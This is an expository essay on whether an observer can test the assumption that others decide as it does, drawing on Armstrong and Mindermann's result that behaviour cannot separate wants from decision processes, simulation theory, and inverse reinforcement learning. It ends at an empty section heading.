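# Testing whether others decide as you do when their behaviour cannot settle it

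## Why predicting behaviour cannot show that others decide as you do

Researchers in several disciplines infer what people want from what they do. Economists who study revealed preference treat a buyer's choices as evidence of what the buyer values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward and a machine learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. Computer scientists also study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and tries to recover the reward. Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning both need a premise about how the person being observed turns wants into actions. If Ann buys cake every day, she may want cake, or she may want to live on salad but lack the willpower.

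The usual premise is that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) object in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that much human error is systematic. People change their minds about the future in predictable ways, forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs. An observer who expects only random slips will interpret a mistake that someone makes every day as a preference.

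Observers can also easily assume, before seeing the evidence, that another agent turns wants into actions much as they do. This assumption is called the self-derived prior. People who hold it may think experience confirms it, because the predictions they base on it keep coming true. But many combinations of wants and decision processes lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an observer who assumed any of the others would have predicted that behaviour just as well.

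### Reward functions, planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism separates wants from decision processes. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person or a program. It acts in an environment, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of state and action. A policy, π, specifies what the agent would do in every state, including states that never come up, so it contains far more than a record of past behaviour.

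The planner, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the agent's competence and biases. An agent with planner p and reward function R follows the policy p(R). When p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the pair compatible with π.

For convenience, they consider only policies that pick one action in each state. This still covers more complicated agents, since a state can include the agent's whole history. They also assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. Real observers see only part of what an agent would do, so they cannot learn anything from behaviour that a perfectly informed observer could not.

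Ann's case can be modelled with one state, the café counter, and two actions, buying cake and buying salad. Ben, who stands behind her in the queue, also buys cake every day, against his own judgement. Suppose his reward function gives salad 0.5 and cake 0, but his planner adds 1 to any tempting option before comparing them. Cake then scores 1 and salad 0.5, so Ben buys the cake and regrets it. When he sees Ann buy cake, he assumes that she decides as he does and concludes that she wants salad but yields to temptation.

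Ben concludes that Ann wants salad because he assumes that she shares his wants as well as his planner, with its weakness for temptation. The planner alone would not rule out that she wants cake, since a person who both wants cake and feels tempted by it also buys it.

### Who assumes that others decide as they do

Philosophers and psychologists call this idea simulation theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed its modern form in separate articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended it from 1989 onwards, most fully in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player predicting an opponent's move. The player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, feeds them into the mechanism that makes the player's own decisions, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent.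 Defenders of the main rival account, theory-theory, hold that people instead use stored knowledge about how minds work. Someone who simulates can do without most of that knowledge because they use their own mind to work out the decision.

In the notation above, the chess player computes p(R) with the opponent's R and the player's own p. To find out what somebody wants, an observer works backwards, trying different reward functions until the observer's own planner returns the observed behaviour. This procedure never checks whether the other person has the same planner. Goldman's version of simulation theory is an empirical account of how people form their views of one another, and it could be entirely correct even if many of those views were wrong.

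Researchers who want machines to understand other agents have taken up the same idea. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes it a principle that a machine with no evidence about another agent should simulate that agent with its own thinking process. Another of Cuzzolin's principles is that the machine should keep updating its models as it gains experience. The machine therefore starts with a prior based on itself, and can move away from that prior only if its experience is of a kind that can correct it. *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025) describes artificial agents that invent pictures to communicate and use models of their own cognition to represent the agent they are communicating with. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, use a trained agent's own dynamics as a prior about agents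 in general.

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, spell out what such an inference requires. Their hypothetical agent records behaviour as pairs of situations and responses, and it uses the same internal symbol for a response whether it acts itself or watches somebody else act. Seeing another individual act therefore calls up the agent's own experiences of acting that way. The agent knows why it would have chosen the response and assumes the other had the same reason. When it sees someone suffer, it recalls its own suffering and infers that the sufferer wants the suffering to stop. Bennett and Maruyama say that this works only if both agents have similar compulsions and past experiences; otherwise each would form a very different idea of what the behaviour was for. They assume that this condition holds and offer no way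 to test it. Their agent, like Ben, also attributes its own goals to the other, along with its way of pursuing them.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more modest premise, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality. His reason is that people largely agree in such judgements. Nearly everyone would say that a man who goes red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and that drink makes people worse at carrying out long-term plans. Angry and drunk people would mostly say so too. Armstrong explains this agreement by proposing that humans share the machinery with which they assess one another, and that each person tends to assess others with the same machinery they use to assess themselves. He does not think that the division into preferences and rationality is a natural fact about the world, and he offers the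 premise as a normative assumption, meaning a premise about an agent's values or rationality that nobody can deduce from the agent's behaviour.

"Informative" has to be a weaker word than "the same", because people don't always explain behaviour or judge rationality alike. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even where people agree, their agreement is limited evidence, because if everyone assesses others using the same mental process, they will reach similar verdicts whether or not that process is accurate.

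### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem concerns how far a policy narrows down the decompositions behind it. It has two halves.

*Theorem 1.* For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For every planner p, and every policy π that p returns for at least one reward function, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

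To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so it returns π for R. For the second half, the condition on π guarantees that some reward function leads p to π, so let R be that function.

The first half of the theorem implies that even complete knowledge of what Ann does in every possible situation rules out no reward function. She may want to eat cake, to eat salad, or to ruin the café, and for each of these wants, some planner would turn it into exactly the behaviour she shows.

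The second half bears more directly on the self-derived prior. Ben can keep believing that Ann has his planner as long as his planner would return her policy for some reward function. At the café counter, either purchase meets that condition. Ann buys cake, so Ben says that she wants salad a little and gives in to temptation. If she had bought salad, he could have said that she wants it very much. With salad at 1 and cake at −0.5, temptation raises cake only to 0.5, so his planner would still choose salad. Ben could have found a reward function that made his planner fit whatever she bought, so finding one is no evidence that she has his planner.

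Behaviour can still refute a planner that is rigid enough. A planner that returns "buy cake" for every reward function fails the first time Ann buys salad. To refute a planner, the policy must be one it could not produce under any reward function, which is less likely the more flexible the planner is.

Armstrong, in an informal account of the same result, gives an example in which the observer knows even the agent's program. A simple machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button, and changes back if the outsider presses the switch again. Three descriptions of what the machine wants fit everything it does. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch overrides its will, as forced brain surgery would. It may want the second button pressed, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or it may always want whichever button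 it is pressing, in which case the switch changes what it wants.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two milder forms of ambiguity. The first is harmless: doubling all of an agent's rewards, or adding a constant to each, does not change its order of preference. The second is that even an agent who chooses perfectly may behave in a way that fits several different reward functions in the one environment where it is observed. Some early methods used a rule to choose among these functions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell chose a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy beat every alternative by a margin. Observing the perfect chooser in enough different environments removes this second ambiguity. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 arises because the agent may choose badly in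 unknown ways, and observing it in more environments need not remove it.

The cost of a wrong guess can be high for an agent that means to act on somebody else's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, the gap between the reward that the best possible policy would collect and the reward that the policy actually followed collects. They borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy π a helper follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

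max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Since behaviour excludes no reward function, it does not exclude that one.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the planner in the proof of Theorem 1, even though that planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

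They first construct three "degenerate" decompositions, which fit any policy π but which nobody would accept as an account of a human.

The first pair combines the planner Fπ, which returns π for every reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. The second pair combines the greedy planner G, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, with a reward function Rπ that gives 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. This agent wants to do exactly what it does, and chooses perfectly. The third pair reverses the sign of both parts of the second. The planner −G takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function −Rπ gives −1 to the prescribed action and 0 to the others, so this agent always does what it wants least.

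In Ann's case the second pair does not look degenerate, because with a single choice between cake and salad, Rπ amounts to a liking for cake. It becomes absurd only when applied to her whole life, where it implies that she wanted every mistake she made, including wrong turns, typos and forgotten birthdays.

Changing the signs of both the planner and the rewards turns any decomposition into another that fits equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that first reverses all the rewards and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). In Ben's account of Ann, this change gives a woman who prefers cake to salad. Her planner reverses this preference, but she then gives in to temptation, so the two defects cancel and she ends up with cake.

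Favouring simplicity does not rule out these pairs. The shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R) can be extended to output the first degenerate pair. The added instructions apply p to R, which yields π, then build the planner that returns π for every input and set the reward to zero. These instructions have a fixed length, c, however complicated the agent is. The shortest program for the first degenerate pair is therefore at most c longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair, including the true one. Similar additions produce the other two degenerate pairs, and the negated pair needs only added instructions to reverse the signs.

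All of this depends on the choice of programming language. A contrived language could encode the true pair as a single symbol and make every other pair extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as applying a function or flipping a sign take little code. They concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

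The result so far shows that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. The pair that people would endorse, which contains a human being's real wants and biases, could still be equally simple or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex, and their argument here is qualitative. An irrelevant number can influence what people will pay, and the planner must specify how large this effect is for each person and why it is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a policy does not contain this information in an easily usable form, and that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple method for extracting it.

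This is the weaker half of the argument. The endorsed pair is complicated, but it could still be the simplest one that generates the behaviour. Human conduct is complicated too, and real wants working through real biases might be the shortest way to produce it. An opponent can also object that the reasoning, if sound, would undermine physics, since one can always replace natural laws and initial conditions with a "law" that merely lists everything that happens, and physicists are right to ignore such constructions. So a search for the simplest decomposition might find the true one, with the degenerate pairs a few instructions longer.

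Even if that is so, a lead of a few instructions is a poor reason to prefer one pair over another, because the choice of programming language can shift the lengths by a similar amount. This matters most for the negated pair, which differs only by some minus signs. A helper who confuses R with −R will try to give people what they least want, whereas a physicist who confuses two equivalent formulations of a law still makes the same predictions.

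Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count a program's running time, and argue that the degenerate pairs stay near the minimum, though for two of the three pairs this requires a planner that can read the reward function's code as well as its values. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs as they stand, but one can divide the states into two groups, use one degenerate pair in each, and so spread the complexity as evenly as desired.

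Later work on reward inference accepts this point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates it and treats inference from behaviour alone as underdetermined unless the observer assumes the right mapping from rewards to behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning a task and therefore performing it badly at first. They begin with an assumption about the planner, specifying in two alternative ways how the learner improves. In each setting, they either prove guarantees for methods of inferring the learner's reward or prove that no guarantee is possible.

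### Why the odds never move

The same conclusion appears in the arithmetic of belief. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy, an observer needs the probability of the policy given R, and that depends on the planner:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the left-hand side has no value without P(p), the probability of each planner before the behaviour is observed. One way to supply P(p) is the self-derived prior, which puts most of the weight on planners like the observer's own. The question is then how Ann's purchases can change that weight.

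Ben's account of Ann has three rivals. She may want cake and choose well. She may want nothing and buy cake by fixed rule. Or she may want salad and reliably pick what she wants least. Bayes' rule governs how evidence shifts the odds between any two such hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁ | evidence) / P(H₂ | evidence) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(evidence | H₁) / P(evidence | H₂)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Under each of the four accounts, Ann buys cake with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, both for each purchase and for a year of purchases together. Multiplying by 1 does not change the odds.

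Allowing for error does not help distinguish the four accounts if they all allow for it equally. Suppose that each account gives Ann a 95 per cent chance of buying cake on any day. Thirty cakes in a row then have a probability of 0.95 to the power of 30 under every account, so this figure cancels when the accounts are compared. If she buys salad one day, the probability is 0.05 under every account, and that cancels too.

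Ben may still be right to become more confident as the days pass. Suppose he also considers a fifth possibility, that Ann tosses a coin at the counter. If she does, the probability of ten cakes in a row is 1 in 1,024. The table shows how ten such days change his beliefs, using starting probabilities chosen for illustration.

| Account of Ann | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she chooses | Before | After ten cakes |
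|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants salad, yields to temptation (Ben's) | 0 | 0.5 | adds 1 to cake, takes the higher | 56% | 70.0% |
| Wants cake, chooses well | 1 | 0 | takes the higher | 16% | 20.0% |
| Wants nothing, follows a rule | 0 | 0 | always takes cake | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Wants salad, picks what she wants least | −1 | 0 | takes the lower | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Tosses a coin | any | any | at random | 20% | 0.02% |

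Ben's belief in his own account has risen from 56 to 70 per cent, and all of the increase has come from the coin account. The four accounts that predict cake have gained its share in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so Ben still considers his own account 3.5 times as likely as the one on which Ann simply likes cake, as he did on the first morning. A record of successful predictions can therefore strengthen an observer's belief in the self-derived prior without favouring it over rivals that predict the same things.

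Ben has watched Ann in only one situation, and the four accounts in the table may disagree about others. Seeing more of her policy may well rule out some of them in their present form. But by Theorem 1, whatever she does, some planner will produce all of her behaviour from a wish for salad and another from a wish for cake. To choose between those two, Ben would need an observation that is more probable under one than under the other, and once he knows her whole policy, none of her further purchases can provide one.

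Suppose another regular at the café buys cake every day and enjoys it without a second thought. She too assumes that Ann decides as she does, so she initially gives 56 per cent to the account that Ann wants cake and chooses well, and 16 per cent to Ben's account. After the same ten days, her confidence in her own account has also risen to 70 per cent, and she and Ben disagree about Ann as much as before.

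## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

Ben and the other regular both think that Ann decides as they do, and no number of purchases will show which of them is right. Other kinds of evidence might, but the two regulars first need a claim that evidence could contradict. "Ann decides as I do" is too loose because it combines several claims, some of which may be true of Ann while others are false.

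### Four claims in one

Ben may mean that Ann has the same planner as he does, so that she would act as he does if she had his wants and beliefs. He may mean that she has the same reward function. He may mean that she shares his beliefs, such as that cake is bad for the heart. Or he may mean that she has the same perceptual access, so that at the café she can see everything on the counter that he can.

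Armstrong and Mindermann treat false beliefs as one of the ways in which a planner can fall short. For testing, it helps to take beliefs out of the planner and make them a second input, B:

π = p(R, B)

Perceptual access matters because it helps to determine B.

An experiment with children shows how one of these claims can fail while the others hold. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, describes how Wimmer and Perner (1983) showed children a puppet, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but children of three to four say that he will look in the cupboard. The younger children may be right that Maxi wants the chocolate and that he will look where he thinks it is, but they credit him with their own knowledge of where it is. Robert Gordon calls this strategy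 of making no allowance for differences "total projection".

The claim about beliefs also needs refining, since people with different experience ought to believe different things. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) considers how an interpreter could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, starting only from facts about Karl as a physical system. He suggests that the interpreter should look for a shared method of learning from evidence, one that would lead to the interpreter's beliefs when applied to the interpreter's life and to Karl's beliefs when applied to Karl's. Lewis treats wants similarly, as the product of beliefs and a shared set of basic values. Ben and Ann may both care about their health, but if Ann has read that cake is harmless, that concern will not make her want salad. Lewis asks only for an approximate match, because upbringing also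 affects methods and values; Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

### What each inference needs

If Ben predicts Ann's choice by asking what he would do himself, he relies on all four claims. If he first adjusts correctly for what she wants and believes, he needs only the claim that her planner is the same as his.

To work out what Ann wants from what she buys, Ben needs to know her planner and her beliefs. If he doesn't know that a pillar hid the salads from her, he could have the right planner and still wrongly conclude that she prefers cake to salad. He doesn't need to share her wants, and if he assumes that he does, he assumes the answer to his question. To work out her beliefs, he needs to know her planner and her wants. To learn about her planner, he needs to find out her wants and beliefs in some other way, which is why agents with known rewards are useful.

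Even with the right planner and the right beliefs, more than one reward function may fit Ben's behaviour, since his planner could lead him to choose cake whether or not he likes it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much ambiguity remains under each of the planners researchers most often assume.

"The same planner" is also a stricter condition than an observer needs. Alvin Goldman, whom Davies quotes, says that simulation works if the observer's decision process is the same as the other agent's or "relevantly similar" to it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way of making "relevantly similar" precise. The central part of their definition, applied to Ben and Ann, is this:

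If p_Ben(R₁) = p_Ann(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ have the same best policies.

Whenever Ben's planner with one reward function produces the same policy as Ann's planner with another, the same actions must be best under both reward functions. Ben can then use his own planner to interpret Ann's behaviour without being misled about what is best for her. The full definition also requires that his planner meet this condition when compared with itself, and that it be able to produce every policy that Ann's can.

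On this standard, some differences between planners are harmless. Suppose the other regular usually buys what she likes best but slips one day in five, while Ann slips one day in twenty. The regular may misjudge how strongly Ann prefers cake, but not whether she prefers it. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes a common pattern of slips can be wrong about the pattern and still meet this standard, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The same is not true of an observer who assumes perfect choice.

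Other differences do matter. Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly every model in use fails if the observer is wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, or about how much less the agent values a reward for each step it has to wait (the agent's discount rate). Suppose Ann cares little about her health in twenty years. If Ben assumes she cares about it as much as he does, he will overestimate how much she likes the cake she eats.

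This result requires the inferred reward function to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, and Skalse and Abate expected small errors about outcomes or discounting to do less harm. However, they later found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very slightly wrong model of the agent can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. An observer who claims only that another agent has "roughly my planner" should therefore say how close the match has to be, and for which inference.

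### Behaviour can refute the claim but not confirm it

Ben can test the claim that Ann has the same planner as he does by asking whether any reward function would make his planner return her policy. If none would, she does not have his planner. If one would, she may have his planner, but by Theorem 1 she could also have a different planner and different wants.

Suppose the café sells cake, salad and soup, but not always all three. Three possible menus have two dishes and one has all three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible policies for choosing a dish from each. As long as each dish has a fixed reward, Ben's planner ranks the dishes in the same order on every menu. Leaving ties aside, three dishes can be ranked in six ways, so his planner can return only six of the 24 policies.

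If Ann buys cake when the menu is cake and salad, but salad when there is also soup, her policy is not among the six, and no fixed rewards for the dishes would make Ben choose as she does. If her policy is among the six, Ben's claim has passed a test it could have failed. But so has the claim that Ann simply picks what she likes best, because that planner returns the same six policies. Ben could favour one claim over the other only by adding a premise about which wants are common.

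The refutation also assumes that Ann's reward for each dish does not depend on the menu. Armstrong and Mindermann define rewards over states and actions, and the menu is part of the state, so under their definition Ben can say that Ann likes salad more on days when there is soup. If he allows such rewards, his planner can return all 24 policies, and nothing Ann buys will count against his claim. He gains similar freedom if he can choose her beliefs to fit what she buys, for instance by supposing that soup on the menu makes her trust the kitchen. To make a claim that her choices could refute, he has to decide which rewards and beliefs he will allow before he looks at what she does.

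Some planners are so flexible that even a full record of behaviour in one environment cannot refute them. A common example is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which chooses better actions more often but sometimes slips:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and chooses perfectly afterwards, and β sets how rarely it slips. Suppose β is 1 and Ann buys cake on 95 per cent of days. The formula fits if cake is worth about 2.94 more to her than salad. If she bought it on 30 per cent of days, the formula would fit if cake were worth about 0.85 less. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action some chance fits this planner for some reward function. Many people would say that they mostly do what is best for them, with the odd slip. If someone else's policy gives every action some chance, their behaviour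 in a single environment cannot refute the claim that they decide this way too.

### How the observer knows its own planner

Ben's policy has as many decompositions as Ann's, so he cannot tell from his own purchases whether he yields to temptation or simply likes cake.

For part of the test, he does not need to know which decomposition is right. He can pretend to want soup, notice what he would choose, and try again with other wants. If no pretended want leads him to Ann's policy, he has evidence against the same-planner claim, even if he does not know how his planner works.

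This procedure can go wrong if the pretence does not engage Ben's planner. Someone who imagines a cake after a large lunch may not feel the temptation that would decide their choice at the counter. Ben may also, instead of simulating, consider the hypothesis "I want soup" and work out what would follow from what he knows about himself. Davies argues that this could amount to using an unspoken psychological theory. A mismatch with Ann would then count against Ben's theory of himself, and her planner might still be the same as his.

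Ben needs more self-knowledge to say what Ann wants. He has to know that what he varied in his imagination was a want and not, for example, the strength of a temptation. According to Davies, Goldman accepts that simulation explains how people attribute mental states to others only by taking their own case for granted. Their own case may also be an unsteady reference point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions.

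Ben also learns of his own wish for salad through regret, but of Ann's wants through what she buys. The philosopher Peter Strawson held that words for mental states must have the same sense whether people apply them to themselves or to others, even though they learn about their own states and other people's differently. Ben therefore has to assume that his regret and her purchases are signs of the same kind of fact. A machine observer might avoid some of these difficulties by reading its own program, but it would still have to work out which parts of the program were its wants.

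### Three levels of access

In the post *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. An observer with black-box access can learn the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in any situation. An observer with white-box access can also follow the algorithm that produces the policy. Structured white-box access adds correct labels for the parts of the algorithm that hold beliefs, hold preferences and select actions. Even complete knowledge of one level does not determine the next.

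Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so a policy does not determine which algorithm produced it. For example, one can always add steps to a program without changing what it does. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well at this stage because it removes these useless steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show what an observer could learn from the algorithm. Alice holds a full house. Only one possible hand of Bob's could beat it, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money, or she may want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by losing. In this hand, the reward functions for the two wants are negatives of each other. One program Alice might run estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both lead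 her to call, but someone who read the program would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

That conclusion relies on the names in the program. Without them, the first program contains only a number that depends on the cards and makes Alice call when it exceeds one half. An observer who labelled this number "chance of losing" would conclude that Alice wants to lose and is very bad at judging cards. Rejecting that label requires a premise about what makes a number in a program stand for one thing and not another.

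Armstrong makes the same point about whole modules. In his diagram of an agent, one can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any of the connections. One can also shrink both modules until they only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. The result is almost exactly the planner that returns the same policy for every reward function. This description is simpler than the sensible one because it needs no boundaries between modules, so a preference for simplicity makes the sensible one harder to select.

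Armstrong proposes adding "structural assumptions". One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and another is that sudden changes in preferences come with large personal crises. Each assumption excludes some of the possible labellings. He does not claim to know how many an observer would need. A few might be enough, but beliefs, preferences and biases might also be so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

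One reader of Armstrong's post thought he was too pessimistic about simplicity. The reader argued that reusable parts make programs shorter. For example, if a description of a hockey game keeps a team's preferences separate from the rest of what it does, little has to change when the teams switch sides. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else, but he agreed that the question was worth investigating by experiment.

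Philosophers have proposed general rules for assigning such labels. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts many of them into information rules and use rules. Under an information rule, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, so the number in Alice's program represents her chance of winning, because it rises when her cards are good. Under a use rule, what a state represents depends on the behaviour it produces. The usual rule for desires is a use rule, under which a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This rule assumes too much for Ben's purposes, because an agent that yields to temptation does not reliably act to bring about what it wants. Chalmers adds that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of what gives mental states their content.

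### What would make the claim true

Whether a label can be correct or only convenient depends on what a preference is. Philosophers and the readers of Armstrong's post disagree about this, and their answers lead to different standards for validating the self-derived prior.

A realist holds that preferences are facts about an agent's internal structure. Ann either has a state that counts as wanting salad or lacks it, whether or not anyone can find out. This fits Ben's view of himself, since he believes that something in him favours salad even on days when another desire outweighs it. There is also some evidence that researchers can identify comparable internal states. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to play the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity.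 When researchers altered that activity to represent a white tile on a square that held a black one, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile, which showed that it was using the representation.

To validate the prior, a realist would look for Ann's and Ben's wants in the same way, then check whether the processes that turn those wants into actions match. So far, as Chalmers notes, most such research concerns belief and knowledge, and little of it concerns desires. The search could also fail because there is nothing to find. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked what would follow if no variable, function or module in a program corresponded to preferences. A realist would then have to conclude that the agent has no preferences, which is hard to accept if the agent complains whenever the cake runs out.

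Interpretivists hold that for Ann to want salad is for the best overall interpretation of her to include that desire. Donald Davidson developed this view for an interpreter who has only behaviour to go on, and Daniel Dennett later defended a related one. Lewis lets the interpreter use every physical fact, including facts about the brain. In his view, words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from a common-sense theory of persons, so nothing counts as a desire unless it roughly fits that theory. The theory includes a principle of charity, by which the interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires a person ought to have. Under its principle of rationalization, those beliefs and desires should also give the person good reasons for their actions.

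This is a strong reply to the problem of degenerate decompositions. The account on which Ann always does what she least wants violates the principle of rationalization throughout her life. Lewis thinks nobody needs evidence to refute it, because what it attributes to her is not what people mean by wanting. Some complain that charity depends on the interpreter's own opinion of what a person ought to want, and Lewis replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" If someone proved that two quite different interpretations satisfied every known principle perfectly, he would conclude that there were more principles to find.

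Lewis is less helpful about Ben. The principle of rationalization supports the view that Ann wants cake, since she buys it, but charity, as Ben would apply it, supports the view that she wants salad, since he thinks people should want it. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles, several compromises may be equally good, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. If Ann is like the thief, Ben has no further fact to discover. Davidson went further and thought, as the philosopher Piers Rawling explains, that many interpretations would always satisfy charity and fit the behaviour.

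Richard Grandy's principle of humanity comes closest to the self-derived prior. As Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy* words it, an interpreter should attribute "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". If all interpretation has to follow this rule, no observation can count against it, and Ben has nothing to test. In *Rationality and Charity*, Thagard and Nisbett object that strong principles of this sort rule out well-supported judgements of irrationality, and they defend a moderate principle that allows them.

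An interpretivist who accepts a moderate principle can still test the prior. Ben would construct an interpretation of Ann that uses his own planner and covers everything she does and says, then check whether it satisfies the principles better than its rivals do. He could easily get this wrong because, as Davies points out, real interpreters see only snippets of anybody's life, while the correct interpretation has to make sense of the whole.

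The third view is that preferences are labels that onlookers supply. The commenter who asked about programs without preferences suggested that an agent's algorithm might contain only some parameters, a, b, c and d, while its preferences are a function of them:

preferences = f(a, b, c, d, …)

Only observers compute f, not the agent itself. This would explain why someone could understand a program completely without finding any preferences in it, and why talk of preferences is still useful. Armstrong largely agreed. He called preferences a way people try to interpret a robot and one another, and said that even the programmer's own labels might be less clear or useful than someone else's. Another commenter saw no special difficulty here, because every model is in some observer's head, and observers draw even the boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

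If preferences are labels, Ben can still be right or wrong about whether Ann has the same planner as he does, once he has chosen f. He checks by applying the same f to both of them. He can show that this f is useful, for instance because it lets him predict how Ann will change her plans when she learns something new, but he cannot show that it is the true one. An onlooker with a different f might find that Ann's planner differs from Ben's, without either Ben or the onlooker being mistaken.

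### The premise that each test needs

Whichever view Ben takes, he needs another premise before he can learn anything about Ann's planner from an observation. Suppose the café moves the cakes out of sight and Ann starts to buy salad. Ben may say that the café removed a temptation and that she can now do what she wanted all along. The other regular may say that the sight of cake makes Ann want it, so moving the cakes changed her wants. Ben can count the result in his favour only if he assumes that the move did not change her reward function. A premise like this, which lets an observation count as evidence about a planner or a reward function, is a linking assumption.

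Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback depend on such assumptions. They ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and use the answers to estimate a reward function that they cannot observe. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this requires a model of how people arrive at their answers, and that a poor model risks a poor estimate. They ran studies to test whether they could influence people to express preferences that fitted the model better. A tester can therefore try to make a linking assumption true as well as check whether it is.

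The assumption must also not depend on the claim being tested. If Ben trusts what Ann says about her motives only because he thinks her mind works like his, her answers cannot confirm that it does. The table gives the assumption behind each of the four main kinds of test.

| Test | What the tester compares | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with known rewards | The reward that the observer infers and the reward that the tester chose | The agent really pursues the chosen reward, and results for such agents carry over to the agent in question |
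| Interventions | Behaviour before and after a change | The change affects only what the tester meant it to affect, such as a temptation or a belief |
| Self-reports | The agent's account of its choice and the observer's account | The process that the agent describes is what causes the report, and the agent and the observer use words such as "want" in the same way |
| Comparison of decision processes | The internal workings of the two agents | The tester has labelled the parts correctly, so that matching parts mean matching planners |

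## Testing the prior on agents whose rewards are known

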